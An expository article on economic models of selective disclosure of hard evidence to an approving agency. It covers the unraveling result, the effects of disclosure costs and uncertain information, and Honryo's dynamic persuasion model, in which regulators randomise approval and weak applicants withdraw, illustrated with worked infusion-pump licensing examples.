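# Approval on selectively disclosed evidence: when decision-makers accept at random and applicants withdraw

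## The approval game and what silence reveals

Many products cannot be sold until someone has reviewed the evidence for them and approved them. Regulators license drugs and certify aircraft, and a large buyer may want proof of quality before signing a contract. Most of the evidence usually comes from the applicant, who wants approval and knows more about the product than the decision-maker does. Game theorists treat this as a problem of persuasion, in which the applicant chooses how much evidence to show and the decision-maker draws conclusions from both what is shown and what is missing. In the solution to some models with several stages of approval, the decision-maker approves with a probability between zero and one, and applicants with poor evidence sometimes withdraw and sometimes continue. This solution grew out of a simpler theory about a seller who speaks only once. The main result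 of that theory is that hiding evidence does not work.

Suppose a firm needs an agency's licence to sell its new infusion pump, a device that feeds a drug into a patient's vein. The firm has run ten tests. Each went well or badly, and only the firm knows how many went well. It brings its test reports to the agency one at a time. After each report, the agency can approve the pump, reject it or ask for more. The firm can bring another report or stop.

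The firm is the sender (he) and the agency is the decision-maker, or DM (she). The sender's type is his private information, here the number j of good results, so a firm with eight good tests is type 8. Before any report arrives, the DM assigns each type a probability f(j). Her expected payoff from approving type j is E_j, which is positive for a pump worth having and negative for one likely to hurt patients. A sender is strong if the DM would approve after seeing all his evidence, and weak if she would reject. A wrong approval is licensing a pump she would have refused on the full record, such as a type-3 pump, and a wrong rejection is refusing one she would have licensed, such as a type-8 pump.

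The test reports are hard evidence, meaning that the firm can withhold them but cannot forge them. A firm with six good reports and four bad ones practises selective disclosure if it shows only the good ones.

Players may also use mixed strategies, as when a type-3 firm brings its second report with probability 0.4 and otherwise withdraws. These strategies do not require deliberate randomization, since a firm may not know how strict its reviewer is. Jiang (2020), in *Equilibrium Refinement in Finite Evidence Games*, uses an idea of this kind from Harsanyi, giving the DM a small leaning for or against approval that the sender cannot observe.

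Nearly all of this work uses perfect Bayesian equilibrium as its solution concept. *Persuasion with Verifiable Information* (Titova and Zhang, 2025) defines it for hard evidence. Each type of sender picks the best message available to him, and the DM picks the best action given her beliefs. She updates those beliefs by Bayes' rule wherever she can and never believes anything the evidence rules out. In equilibrium, an agency therefore cannot plan to ignore all reports and reject everybody, because it would want to approve after seeing ten good results. Bayes' rule does not determine beliefs after a move that nobody makes in equilibrium, so the DM may then hold a range of beliefs. This is one reason why games of this kind often have several equilibria.

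### Unraveling

This example leaves out the stages for now. The agency licenses the pump for a number of hospitals equal to the quality it expects, rather than giving a yes or no. The pump's quality can be 0, 30 or 90, each equally likely. The firm knows the quality, can prove it at no cost, and wants as many hospitals as it can get.

Suppose that no firm disclosed anything. The agency would grant the average, 40 hospitals. A firm with quality 90 would get 50 more by disclosing, so it discloses. A firm with quality 30 would stay silent, because 40 is more than it would get by disclosing. But the agency can infer that a silent firm has quality 0 or 30, so it grants the average of those, 15. A firm with quality 30 then does better by disclosing too. Only a firm with quality 0 still has any reason to be silent, so the agency grants a silent firm nothing, and a firm with quality 0 gets nothing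 whether it discloses or not.

Economists call this unraveling. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, illustrated it with a box that might hold anywhere from zero to a hundred apples. A seller who says nothing about the number must have an empty box, since with three apples he could have said "at least three". If he says "at least six", there are exactly six, because with seven he would have said "at least seven". Buyers can reason this way without any experience of the seller, as long as they know what he wants. Grossman deliberately chose a monopolist facing first-time customers, because that seller has the most to gain from misleading people, and found that even he discloses everything. If that is right, a legal duty to disclose adds nothing to a law against lying.

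Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same result for a salesman who holds several pieces of data and may report or conceal each one, and he proposed the same kind of game as a model of a regulated firm facing its regulator. His proof is an accounting argument, which the pump numbers can illustrate. Any firm can secure its true quality by disclosing, so the three types get at least 0, 30 and 90. A DM who updates correctly is right on average, so the numbers she grants must average 40 across the types. Since 0, 30 and 90 already average 40, no type can get more than its true quality, and a weak firm gains nothing by hiding among better ones. Milgrom calls the buyer's attitude "extreme skepticism", meaning that she assumes whatever the salesman withholds is as bad as it could be.

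The argument depends heavily on three premises. Disclosure must be free, the evidence must be impossible to forge (or a guarantee must make lying pointless), and the DM must know that the sender holds the evidence. Milgrom concedes that the last premise is demanding, since the buyer must in effect be able to verify the statement "I have reported everything I know." In the pump example, the agency would have to know that there were exactly ten tests.

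The unraveling argument also assumes that the receiver can respond to small differences in quality. Grossman's buyer can pay a little more for a slightly better product, and Milgrom's can buy a little more of it, but a licensing agency can often only approve or refuse. Titova and Zhang point out that a sender facing such a choice may not reveal everything, because a high-quality sender does not mind being pooled with lower-quality ones as long as it is approved. Suppose the agency's payoff from approving a pump is its quality minus 20, so that the three types are worth −20, 10 and 70 to it. If every firm is silent, the average payoff is 20 and the agency approves. No firm can gain by disclosing, and one licence in three is a wrong approval. The unraveled outcome is also an equilibrium. If the agency treats silence as quality 0, the firms with quality 30 and 90 disclose, and only the firm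 with quality 0 stays silent. The theory does not settle which equilibrium to expect. The silent one requires that approval be worthwhile on average. If the agency's payoff is quality minus 50 instead, the average is −10, so the agency refuses silent applicants and the firm with quality 90 has to disclose to be approved.

### Silence with more than one meaning

Managers of listed companies often withhold forecasts, even when releasing them would not harm the business. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, set out to explain why. The explanation that later work has built on drops the assumption that everyone knows the manager is informed, and allows that some managers have nothing to disclose and cannot prove it. Smith works through this explanation in detail in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*.

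Suppose the agency has that doubt about the pump maker. With probability 1/4 the firm has no proof of its quality, and its pump is then worth 40 on average. Firms that can prove a quality of 90 or 30 still disclose. Two groups of equal size now stay silent. A quarter of all firms have no evidence, and another quarter (a third of the remaining three quarters) know their quality is 0. The agency's best estimate for a silent firm is therefore halfway between 40 and 0, which is 20. That is less than 30, so the middling firm is right to disclose, and more than 0, so the worst firm now gains by staying silent. The firm with no evidence loses, because it gets 20 hospitals instead of the 40 its average quality would have earned.

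When quality varies continuously, the firms that hide evidence form a block at the bottom. Let quality lie anywhere between 0 and 90 with equal likelihood, so that the average is 45, and keep the 1/4 chance of no evidence. Informed firms disclose above some threshold T and withhold below it. A firm exactly at the threshold must be indifferent, so T has to equal the agency's estimate of a silent firm. Write p for the probability of having no evidence, μ for average quality and F(T) for the share of qualities below T. The condition in Smith's lecture is then

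T = [pμ + (1 − p) F(T) E(x | x < T)] / [p + (1 − p) F(T)],

where E(x | x < T) is the average quality of the firms below the threshold. With the pump numbers the solution is T = 30. A third of the informed firms fall below 30, which makes them a quarter of all firms, exactly as many as have no evidence. The hiders average 15 and the firms without evidence average 45, so the agency's estimate is 30, as it should be.

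Smith shows that the threshold is unique, always lies below average quality, and rises with p. For evenly spread qualities the condition simplifies to T = 90√p/(1 + √p). Because of the square root, even a small p raises the threshold substantially. If only one firm in a hundred lacks evidence, the threshold is still about 8, and the bottom eleventh of the informed firms can hide.

Jung and Kwon (1988), in *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers*, developed the same idea. They also observed that if investors learn bad news from another source, a manager who had kept quiet may come forward to show that things are less bad than they fear, which reveals that he had been withholding information. Shin (1994), in *The Burden of Proof in a Game of Persuasion*, studied similar uncertainty in a dispute between two parties. An arbitrator sets the compensation that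 a defendant owes a plaintiff, relying on what the two submit without knowing how precise their information is. The unraveling argument fails in this setting, but in some equilibria the arbitrator can follow a fairly simple rule, which Shin uses to work out how she should adjust as the parties' information changes.

The argument also fails when disclosure is costly. Verrecchia showed in 1983 that a manager known to be informed will still withhold information if it is expensive to produce and verify, or if competitors can use it. If disclosure costs c, a firm at the threshold T is indifferent between disclosing, which gives it T − c, and staying silent, which gives it the average quality below T. In the pump example, now that the agency knows the firm has evidence, that average is T/2, so the threshold is 2c. If presenting the proof costs the firm the equivalent of 10 hospitals, firms below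 20 stay silent and the agency grants each of them 10. At a cost of 45 or more, nobody discloses. Richarson (2001), in *Discretionary Disclosure*, notes Verrecchia's related 1990 result that more precise evidence lowers the threshold, because withholding it does a firm more damage.

The agency's estimates are still right on average in this version, so disclosure is a waste for firms. The average grant is 45 hospitals whether or not firms disclose, but seven firms in nine pay the 10 to disclose. A firm that did not yet know its quality would promise never to disclose if the promise were credible.

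In practice, different premises fail in different cases. Smith uses the cost of disclosure to explain silence when managers clearly have the information, such as the profits of separate business segments, which are in the firm's own accounts. Doubt about whether evidence exists fits drug companies better, because outsiders do not know when trial results arrive. It also fits the case of an agency that cannot tell whether a pump maker ran ten tests or six. Neither theory explains everything managers do. Smith reports an estimate by Bertomeu, Marinovic and Ma that models of voluntary disclosure cannot account for how often managers volunteer bad news, and suggests that fear of lawsuits and concern for reputation may contribute.

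Combining a yes-or-no decision with doubt about whether evidence exists can make the outcome much worse for everybody. Jiang's example is an aircraft manufacturer seeking certification from the US Federal Aviation Administration. The design is good or bad with equal probability. A bad design leaves bad evidence, such as mechanical failures in test flights, two times out of three; otherwise there is no evidence. The regulator gains 1 by approving a good design and loses 2 by approving a bad one, so it wants to be at least two-thirds sure that the design is good. If the manufacturer disclosed every failure, an empty file would mean a 75% chance that the design was good, and the regulator would approve. But then the manufacturer would do better to hide the failures. If it always hid them, the regulator would learn nothing from an empty file and would reject, because the chance of a good design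 would still be 50%. Any chance of approval on an empty file, however small, makes hiding worthwhile. So in every perfect Bayesian equilibrium the regulator rejects every design, including the good ones. If the manufacturer also gets a tiny reward for candour, both sides randomize. The manufacturer hides bad evidence a quarter of the time, and the regulator approves an empty file with a probability as tiny as the reward.

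### What a sequence of stages adds

So far the DM has read whatever the sender chose to show. In practice her time is limited, and Milgrom covers this case with a version in which the buyer can take in only k of the salesman's N observations. In one equilibrium, he reports his k best, and she assumes that each of the others is no better than the worst one he has shown. An agency with time for three graded reports out of ten would see the firm's top three and assume that the other seven are no better than the worst of those. In this version, however, the limit is fixed in advance and everything happens at once.

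Honryo (2012), in *Essays on Communication in Game Theory*, lets the DM decide as she goes how much evidence to read. The sender holds a fixed number of pieces of hard evidence, each good or bad, and can reveal at most one per period. Presenting a piece directly reduces his payoff, while silence does not, and every delay reduces hers. Honryo's motivating case is an entrepreneur who explains a start-up to a venture capitalist one aspect at a time. Unraveling fails here because the DM is unwilling to wait long enough to learn everything, a reason missing from the one-stage models.

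When disclosure happens in stages, the sender can stop partway. The agency learns different things from a pump maker who says nothing on the first day and one who falls silent after three good reports. The second cannot recover the cost of presenting those reports, so he weighs only the cost of the next one against his chances from there on. If evidence is still coming in, he must also consider what he may soon learn, as Guttman, Kremer and Skrzypacz (2011) observe of a manager deciding whether to disclose a piece of news.

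The DM, meanwhile, can decide early. After four good reports, the agency may think a fifth is hardly worth the wait and approve, knowing that the other six tests might all have failed. Or it may refuse a firm that has eight good results but has shown only two. The timing of approval and the timing of withdrawal depend on each other, since a weak firm will keep going only if it expects approval soon, and the agency is willing to approve soon only if most weak firms have already withdrawn.

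## Why a fixed evidence requirement breaks down

An agency that reviews applications in stages could require the same evidence from every firm, such as two good reports. In his 2012 dissertation, Honryo showed that this rule can be self-defeating if reviewing costs the agency something and nothing binds it to the rule. He later published the model as *Dynamic persuasion* (2018). In equilibrium, the agency instead sometimes approves early, and some weak firms apply in the hope that it will.

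In this model, the decision-maker knows how many pieces of evidence the sender holds, N, but not how many are good. Her payoff, E_j, rises with the number of good pieces, from negative if all are bad to positive if all are good. She moves first and can approve, reject or ask for evidence. Each time she asks, the sender shows a good piece, shows a bad piece or stays silent. The game ends when she approves or rejects.

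Each piece of evidence the sender shows costs him c and costs the DM k. A period of silence costs the sender nothing and costs the DM k_S. Honryo interprets c as the effort of formulating and explaining an argument, and k as mainly the cost of a delayed decision. Approval is worth V to the sender, where V is at least c. The costs add up, so a sender who wins approval with his third piece ends with V − 3c, and one who gives up after three pieces ends with −3c.

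Suppose that the pump maker has run just two tests, and that the agency starts with these beliefs and payoffs:

| Good reports (type j) | Prior probability f(j) | Agency's payoff from approval E_j |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3 | −0.8 |
| 1 | 0.4 | −0.4 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.8 |

Approving every firm would give the agency an average payoff of −0.16, so without evidence it would reject them all. Examining a report costs the agency k = 0.1, and a silent period costs it k_S = 0.05. Bringing a report costs the firm c = 0.2, and a licence is worth V = 1 to it. Types 0 and 1 are both weak, but a type-0 firm has no good report to bring. A type-1 firm is harder to screen out because it looks exactly like a type-2 firm until the agency asks for a second good report.

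### The cycle

Suppose the agency always asks for two good reports and rejects any firm that cannot produce both. A type-1 firm would spend 0.2 on its first report and get nothing for it, so it submits nothing. Only type-2 firms then submit a first report, so that report is enough to prove that the firm is strong. The second report costs the agency 0.1 to examine and cannot change its decision, so the agency approves after the first report and gets 0.8 instead of 0.7.

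Once firms expect this, a type-1 firm can spend 0.2 and get a licence worth 1, so every type-1 firm applies. Four in seven of the firms that bring a good first report are now weak. Approving them all gives the agency about 0.11 per firm, while asking for the second report gives it about 0.27, because it can then refuse the weak ones. The agency goes back to requiring two reports, type-1 firms drop out again, and the cycle repeats.

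Requiring a second report helps the agency mainly by deterring type-1 firms from applying. If the threat of this requirement deters all of them, the agency has no reason to enforce it, and if type-1 firms know that the agency won't enforce it, they apply.

Honryo compares this to matching pennies, which Osborne (2004) works through in *Mixed Strategy Equilibrium*. Two people each lay down a coin. The first wins a dollar from the second if the coins match, and loses a dollar to the second if they differ. If the second player shows heads less than half the time, the first should always show tails, but then the second should always show heads. The only stable pattern is for each to show heads half the time, so that neither can gain by changing. In the licensing game, the agency wants to check when type-1 firms are applying, and type-1 firms want to apply when the agency is not checking. Their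 interests are less opposed than in matching pennies, though, because both lose when a type-1 firm brings a report and fails. The firm has wasted 0.2 and the agency has wasted 0.15.

### The equilibrium with two reports

The agency approves with probability a after one good report, and a type-1 firm brings its one good report with probability q instead of staying silent. The agency always approves after two good reports and always rejects a firm that stays silent or shows a bad report.

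A type-1 firm that tries pays c. With probability a it gets the licence. Otherwise the agency asks for another good report, the firm has none, and the application fails. Trying is therefore worth aV − c, and silence is worth nothing. The firm is willing to do either only if

a = c/V = 0.20.

The agency, with one good report in hand, has to weigh approving now against asking again. If the firm is strong, asking again wastes k. If the firm is weak, asking again saves the agency from the loss −E_1, at the price of one silent period. These balance when

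q f(1) (−E_1 − k_S) = f(2) k,

which gives

q = k f(2) / [f(1) (−E_1 − k_S)] = (0.1 × 0.3) / (0.4 × 0.35) = 0.214.

Out of 1,000 firms, all 300 strong firms bring a first report, as do about 86 of the 400 type-1 firms. The weak share among firms with one good report is therefore 86 in 386, or 22%. Approving these firms at once is worth 0.778 × 0.8 − 0.222 × 0.4 = 0.533 per firm to the agency. Asking again is worth 0.778 × 0.7 − 0.222 × 0.05, which is also 0.533. The agency is indifferent between the two, as it must be to choose randomly between them.

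Given this second-stage play, no other probabilities form an equilibrium. If the agency approved after one report 25% of the time, a type-1 firm would gain 0.05 on average by applying, so all of them would apply, and the agency would then want to ask for the second report every time. If it approved only 15% of the time, no type-1 firm would apply, and the agency would then want to approve every time.

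Before any report arrives, the review is worth 0.136 to the agency. Because the agency is indifferent after one good report, this value is the same as if it always approved at that point. Strong firms add 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.210, type-1 firms that try subtract 0.086 × 0.5 = 0.043, and silent firms subtract 0.614 × 0.05 = 0.031. Rejecting every firm without review would give the agency zero, so it chooses to review.

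The agency never refuses a strong firm in this equilibrium, because a strong firm keeps going until it gets its licence. But about 17 of the 86 weak (type-1) firms that try also get one, so roughly one licence in twenty is a wrong approval.

Each side's probability depends on the other side's payoffs, so making reports more expensive for firms does not reduce weak applications. Suppose the cost of bringing a report doubles to c = 0.4. Exactly as many type-1 firms apply as before, because q does not depend on c. But the agency now approves after one report 40% of the time instead of 20%, which doubles wrong approvals to 34 per 1,000 firms. Strong firms are worse off, while the agency is not, because examining fewer second reports makes up for its extra mistakes.

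Lowering the examination cost k keeps weak firms away. If k falls from 0.1 to 0.05, q falls by half, to 0.107, and the value of the review rises from 0.136 to 0.173. A little over half of this gain is the direct saving on reports, and the rest comes from the type-1 firms that no longer try. Honryo also separates the direct effect from the indirect one. If k rises above about 0.25, the review has negative value and the agency rejects every firm without reading any reports.

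The weak share after one good report also doesn't depend on how common type-1 firms were to begin with, because it equals k/(k − E_1 − k_S), which contains no prior probabilities. If type-1 firms became somewhat more common, each would try less often, and the agency's pool would still be 22% weak.

### Success with regret

A strong firm in the baseline case spends at most 0.4 on a licence worth 1. Honryo noticed that a strong sender can end up spending more than V, which he calls "success with regret". Suppose each report costs c = 0.6. The agency approves after one good report with probability 0.6 and asks for a second with probability 0.4. If it asks, the firm must decide whether to spend another 0.6 on a licence it is certain to get. The first 0.6 is already spent, so the firm weighs only the second 0.6 against a licence worth 1. It pays, bringing its total spending to 1.2.

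The firm was nevertheless right to start, because it had a chance of early approval. Its expected payoff at the outset is (V − c)²/V, which is 0.16 here and positive whenever c is below V. If it had known for certain that the agency would insist on both reports, it would not have started, and neither would any other strong firm. With costs this high, the agency can get two reports from a strong firm only if the firm starts in the hope that one will be enough.

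### A lower requirement can survive

The cycle rules out a fixed requirement that would keep type-1 firms out. Honryo gives the condition under which a requirement of one good report, which every type-1 firm can meet, can survive. With E_2 = 0.8, the condition narrowly fails because reviewing every firm on that basis is worth −0.005 to the agency, less than rejecting them all. If a strong firm's pump were worth 0.9, the condition would hold and the review would be worth 0.025.

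More than half the firms that bring one report are weak, so the agency would settle for one only if it expected a request for another to achieve nothing. Suppose that all firms would answer a second request with silence, and that the agency, having learned nothing, would then approve them anyway because firms with one good report are worth approving on average. A strong firm then has no reason to pay for a second report, and the agency has no reason to ask for it. These expectations confirm one another, but the drawback for the agency is that it licenses every type-1 firm. In the mixed equilibrium, which gives a strong firm the same payoff of 0.9, the review would be worth 0.166 to the agency.

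So in the two-report case, the theory requires agencies and firms to randomise only if the second report is to keep out any type-1 firms. Honryo focuses on the mixed equilibrium because it is the best one for the decision-maker. He extends this result to any number of pieces of evidence.

### What the argument needs

The cycle could not start if the agency could commit to asking for the second report. Type-1 firms would stay away, and the agency would keep asking even though it had nothing to learn. But commitment does not always matter in games of this kind. Hancart (2025), in *The (No) Value of Commitment*, gives a general condition under which it adds nothing. Suppose the best rule the DM could announce is changed slightly. If the sender still has a best reply that would have given the DM her full payoff under the original rule, the DM could have done as well without announcing a rule.

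Honryo's game fails Hancart's condition. In the baseline case, the best rule the agency could announce would approve after one good report with probability 0.20, which leaves a type-1 firm just willing to stay silent. At 0.21, every type-1 firm would apply, so this small change in the rule would greatly reduce the agency's payoff. Hancart's condition is sufficient but not necessary, so failing it does not prove that commitment helps the agency. Honryo shows separately that it does in this game.

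In *Persuasion and dynamic communication* (Sher, 2014), the decision-maker also questions a sender about hard evidence, but Sher proves that she gains nothing from commitment. In one of his examples, the sender's case has three features, each 0 or 1, with all eight combinations equally likely. The decision-maker wants to accept if the sum is even, and the sender has time to prove only one feature. If he chooses which feature to prove, her best rule is to accept whenever he proves a 0, and she makes a mistake three times in eight. She does better if she lets him claim a whole combination and then checks one feature at random. A sender she should refuse must lie about at least one feature to be accepted, so she catches him at least a third of the time, and her error rate falls to one in three.

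Sher's DM benefits from randomising over what to ask, because a sender who could predict her question would lie about everything else. Honryo's DM instead randomises over whether to keep asking. Sher limits how much evidence the sender can present but assumes that asking for it takes no effort, so his DM has no effort to save by stopping early.

The agency is tempted to skip the second report only because examining a report has a cost, k. If k were zero, the agency could require two reports from every firm at no loss, and no type-1 firm would apply. With any positive k, this no longer works. At k = 0.001, the agency would still prefer to skip the second report if it were sure the firm was strong, so some type-1 firms must apply, though only about one in 470 does. The agency still approves after one report 20% of the time, because that probability depends on what the firm has to gain and lose,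 which has not changed.

The sender's costs matter in a different way. In many economic models delay hurts people by discounting, meaning that a reward is worth a little less for every period they wait. Honryo points out that a sender who suffers only from discounting never gives up. His reward shrinks but never falls below zero, so he has nothing to lose by carrying on. (Discounting on the DM's side would do no harm to the argument, since she would still have to trade speed against information.)

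Suppose, in the pump example, that reports are free for firms and waiting only makes a licence less valuable. A type-1 firm then loses nothing by bringing its one good report, even if it is certain to fail at the next stage. If all type-1 firms do so, more than half the firms with one good report are weak, and the agency strictly prefers to ask for the second. The fixed requirement survives because these weak applicants give the agency a reason to enforce it. No weak firm gets a licence, but the agency has to spend time on every one of them, and with the other numbers unchanged the review is worth 0.105 to it instead of 0.136. The requirement therefore breaks down only if weak applicants lose something by trying and will stay away if they expect to fail.

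Honryo also assumes that the sender can show only one piece of evidence per period. If a firm could submit both reports together, and the agency had to read both before deciding, a type-1 firm could not pass for a type-2 firm at any stage and the requirement would hold. But if the agency could stop reading after the first report, a type-1 firm would put its good report first, and the requirement would break down again. Honryo leaves the case of several pieces at once for later work.

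Finally, the sender has all his evidence from the start. *Keeping the Listener Engaged* (Che, Kim and Mierendorff, 2020) instead considers a sender who has to generate information over time at a cost. Processing it is also costly for the receiver, and neither can commit to future actions. In equilibria where behaviour depends only on the current state of play, persuasion may collapse altogether, and when the costs are small enough, the outcome can be anything from the sender's favourite to full revelation. Costs on both sides and a lack of commitment therefore don't determine by themselves how a review will go. Even in the pump example, the review can collapse if the agency expects to approve after one report and so refuses to open the file.

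### Who tosses the coin?

An obvious objection is that agencies do not decide at random. An official with one good report makes up her mind about it. Even if she were willing to randomise, it is hard to see why she would approve exactly 20% of the time. She is indifferent between approving and rejecting, so 10% or 70% would suit her equally well, and she gains nothing personally by keeping type-1 firms indifferent.

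The usual answer is purification, which Jiang borrows from Harsanyi. It is the idea that a deliberate choice looks random to anyone who cannot see the private reasons behind it.

Suppose that the cost of examining a report, k, differs a little between reviewers because some are busier than others. It is evenly spread between 0.09 and 0.11, and a firm does not know which reviewer it will get. After one good report, a reviewer asks for the second if her k is below some cut-off and approves if it is above. A type-1 firm is indifferent about trying when one reviewer in five approves, which puts the cut-off at 0.106. A reviewer with exactly that cost is indifferent only if type-1 firms try with probability 0.106 × 0.3/0.14 = 0.227. Every other reviewer has a definite preference, so no reviewer randomises. For example, a reviewer with k = 0.095 always asks for the second report, and one with k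 = 0.108 never does. As the range of costs narrows around 0.1, the probability that type-1 firms try returns to 0.214.

This also explains why 20% of reviewers approve after one report, even though no reviewer aims for that share. If more than 20% did, all the type-1 firms would apply, and even the busiest reviewers would find a second report worth asking for. If fewer did, type-1 firms would stay away, and the patient reviewers would start approving after one report too.

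Osborne describes another interpretation of a mixed equilibrium that doesn't require private costs, in which players from a large population meet at random. In matching pennies, half the people in each role could always show heads and the other half always tails, and everyone would face the same odds as if each opponent were tossing a coin. Similarly, one in five reviewers at a licensing agency might always approve after a single good report. The weakness is that those reviewers are still indifferent, so only habit keeps the proportions in place, whereas in Harsanyi's version each reviewer has a reason for their choice.

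The same treatment works for the firms. If the cost of preparing a report varies from firm to firm and the agency cannot observe it, the type-1 firms that try are those with the lowest costs. *Random Disclosure Costs* (Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu, 2026) builds a theory of disclosure on this assumption. In its model, a manager knows the cost of releasing a piece of news, but investors know only how such costs are distributed. Two managers with identical news may therefore act differently, and the difference looks random to investors. Dye's model, in which some managers have nothing to disclose, is a special case where the cost is either zero or infinite.

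Bertomeu and his co-authors also fit the model to managers' earnings forecasts and estimate that disclosure costs are high on average and vary widely. Managers also release a good deal of bad news, which they would not do in the standard models, where disclosure costs are not random. This is decent evidence that private costs make disclosure look random in financial markets. But it covers only managers, and the pump example requires the regulator to have private costs too if nobody is to decide by tossing a coin.

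A more technical difficulty is that purification is most reliable when each player moves only once. Bhaskar and Stinchcombe (2024), in *Extensive Games with Randomly Disturbed Payoffs*, add small private shocks to the payoffs in games with several moves and find that the results change when a player moves more than once. One of their cases is the centipede game, in which two players take turns to end the game or let it continue. In the standard solution, the first player ends it at once. If she lets it continue, the second player cannot be confident that she will end it at her next turn, however small the shocks are, because whatever private reason led to her unexpected first move may still apply.

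The agency in Honryo's game also moves more than once, and firms can learn about its costs from its moves. A reviewer who asks for a second report shows that she is patient. With only two reports, this doesn't change what firms do, because by then a type-1 firm has nothing left to show and a type-2 firm brings its second report whatever kind of reviewer it faces. It could matter a great deal in a longer review. A firm with three good reports, in a case that calls for five, would have to lower its hopes of early approval each time the reviewer asked for another. Honryo lists private costs on both sides among the extensions he has not worked out. He expects the strategies to become more complicated, because each side would learn something about the other from the fact that the review is still going on.

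## How weak applicants drop out over many stages

With two reports, the agency only has to tell firms with one good result from firms with two. In a longer review, it has to keep out more types of weak firm, which all look the same after the first good report. Honryo analyzes reviews with any number of reports. In the equilibrium that is best for the agency, most weak firms never apply, and the rest drop out one type at a time as they run out of good reports.

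### What all the equilibria have in common

Long reviews have many equilibria, but in all of them a firm that shows a report has at least a c/V chance of immediate approval. Suppose the agency has seen three good reports and asks for a fourth. Asking is costly, so the agency must expect some of the remaining firms to fail at the next step. Those firms can gain from their third report only if they are approved immediately, and if the chance of that is below c/V, they would do better to stop after two. But without them the agency would learn nothing from a fourth report, so it would approve every firm after the third.

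So once a firm has shown a report, approving it is always among the agency's best choices. The agency can strictly prefer to ask for evidence only at the start, before the firm has spent anything. As in the case with two reports, the value of a review is therefore the same as if the agency approved every firm that brought a first report.

Silence never leads straight to approval. The agency is willing to approve after any report, so if it were also willing to approve after silence, it would approve whatever the firm did. It could then have avoided a period's delay by approving earlier. Honryo notes that claims made without evidence have the same effect as silence, so a firm gains nothing by assuring the agency that its other tests went well. The result about silence covers only silences that occur in equilibrium. The one-report requirement described earlier relies on the agency's willingness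 to approve after an unanswered request, but the agency never makes that request.

The agency approves a firm with certainty only after a good report. If it did so after silence or a bad report, even the weakest firm still in the review could win approval, and the agency's last request would have screened nobody out.

A bad report can still help a firm. Suppose the pump maker has run many tests and needs only a few good results. The agency might expect serious applicants to open with a bad report, and assume that a firm opening with a good one has no other good ones. Serious firms then open with a bad report, and because this costs them something, it sets them apart from firms that stay silent. In any equilibrium of this kind, the chance of approval after a bad report is c/V. If it were higher, weak firms that were about to give up would instead show one of their many bad reports.

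Sequential equilibrium, a stricter solution concept, does not rule this out. It requires beliefs after an unexpected move to make sense as the result of small mistakes, but Honryo proves that every outcome of a perfect Bayesian equilibrium in his game is also the outcome of a sequential equilibrium.

### Equilibria that waste effort

Honryo instead narrows the set of equilibria to the Pareto-efficient ones, where no other equilibrium is better for one side and at least as good for the other. In all of these, firms never show bad reports, the agency immediately rejects a firm that shows no report, and a good report leads to approval with probability c/V or 1.

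The rule about silence holds because a silent period costs the agency something and cannot win the firm a licence, so neither side loses by skipping it. Now suppose c/V is 20% and the agency approves 50% of the time after the third good report. Every firm with a third good report then gains by showing it. If the agency approved all of them at that point, firms would get their licences sooner and the agency would be no worse off, because approval was already one of its best choices.

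Bad reports are harder to rule out. Skipping them does not hurt firms, because a c/V chance of approval only just covers the cost of the report. But the agency does benefit from them. A firm whose tests all went well has no bad report to show, so it has to drop out at some stage. The agency then has fewer strong firms to examine, and so fewer weak ones imitating them. Honryo's proof shows that this gain is always smaller than the loss of the best applicants.

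As with two reports, a strong firm that enters an efficient review always gets its licence. The agency wrongly rejects firms only if it refuses everybody without looking at any evidence.

### Working backwards from the last report

Suppose that the pump maker has run three tests, and that only a firm with three good results is strong.

| Good reports (type j) | Prior probability f(j) | Agency's payoff from approval E_j |
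|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | −0.90 |
| 1 | 0.25 | −0.70 |
| 2 | 0.20 | −0.35 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.80 |

Examining a report and waiting through a silent period each cost the agency 0.05. As before, a report costs the firm 0.2 and a licence is worth 1 to it. Approving every firm would give the agency an average payoff of −0.315, so without a review it would reject them all.

The agency always approves after three good reports and approves with probability 0.2 after one or two. As in the two-report case, this probability makes a weak firm indifferent at each step between continuing and stopping. We still need to find how many weak firms must start for the agency to be indifferent too.

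Let A_t be the share of all firms that would show at least t good reports if nobody got early approval, and let D_t(j) be the share that are type j and would stop after exactly t. The agency is indifferent after t reports if

Σ_j D_t(j) (−E_j − k_S) = k A_{t+1}.

The left side is what the agency saves by asking for another report, because firms that stop reveal that they are weak. The right side is the cost of examining reports from the firms that continue. Early approvals do not affect the equation, because they remove the same proportion of every type.

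The calculation works backward from the last stage. All type-3 firms complete every stage, so A_3 is 0.25. The firms that stop after two reports are type 2, and refusing one of them saves 0.35 − 0.05 = 0.30. The equation becomes 0.30 × D_2 = 0.05 × 0.25, so D_2 is 0.0417. Since type-2 firms make up 0.20 of all firms, each starts with probability 0.208.

One step earlier, A_2 is 0.25 + 0.0417 = 0.2917. If the firms that stop after one report are all type 1, refusing each of them saves 0.65. Then 0.65 × D_1 = 0.05 × 0.2917, so D_1 is 0.0224 and a type-1 firm starts with probability 0.090.

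Type-2 firms start more often than type-1 firms because they do less harm, so it takes more of them to make the next report worth asking for. Once a weak firm starts, it shows every good report it has, so its only random choice is whether to start. For every 1,000 firms, the review goes as follows.

| Stage | Type 1 | Type 2 | Type 3 | Weak share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Show a first report | 22 | 42 | 250 | 20% |
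| Get approval after it | 4 | 8 | 50 | 20% |
| Show a second report | 0 | 33 | 200 | 14% |
| Get approval after it | 0 | 7 | 40 | 14% |
| Show a third report and get approval | 0 | 0 | 160 | 0% |

The other 686 firms stay silent from the start, including 228 of the 250 type-1 firms and 158 of the 200 type-2 firms. The 18 type-1 firms still in the review fall silent when the agency asks for a second report, and the remaining 27 type-2 firms do so when it asks for a third. Weak firms get 19 licences, about 7% of the total, and the review is worth 0.120 to the agency.

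### Why the best equilibrium is the longest

The agency's indifference determines how much harm a request must be able to prevent, but not which weak firms would have caused it. In the example, type-2 firms could replace type-1 firms at the second step by showing one good report and then withdrawing while still holding another. They would lose nothing, since they are indifferent at every step. But refusing a type-2 firm prevents only 0.30 in harm, so it would take 49 of them to replace the 22 type-1 firms, and the value of the review would fall from 0.120 to 0.118.

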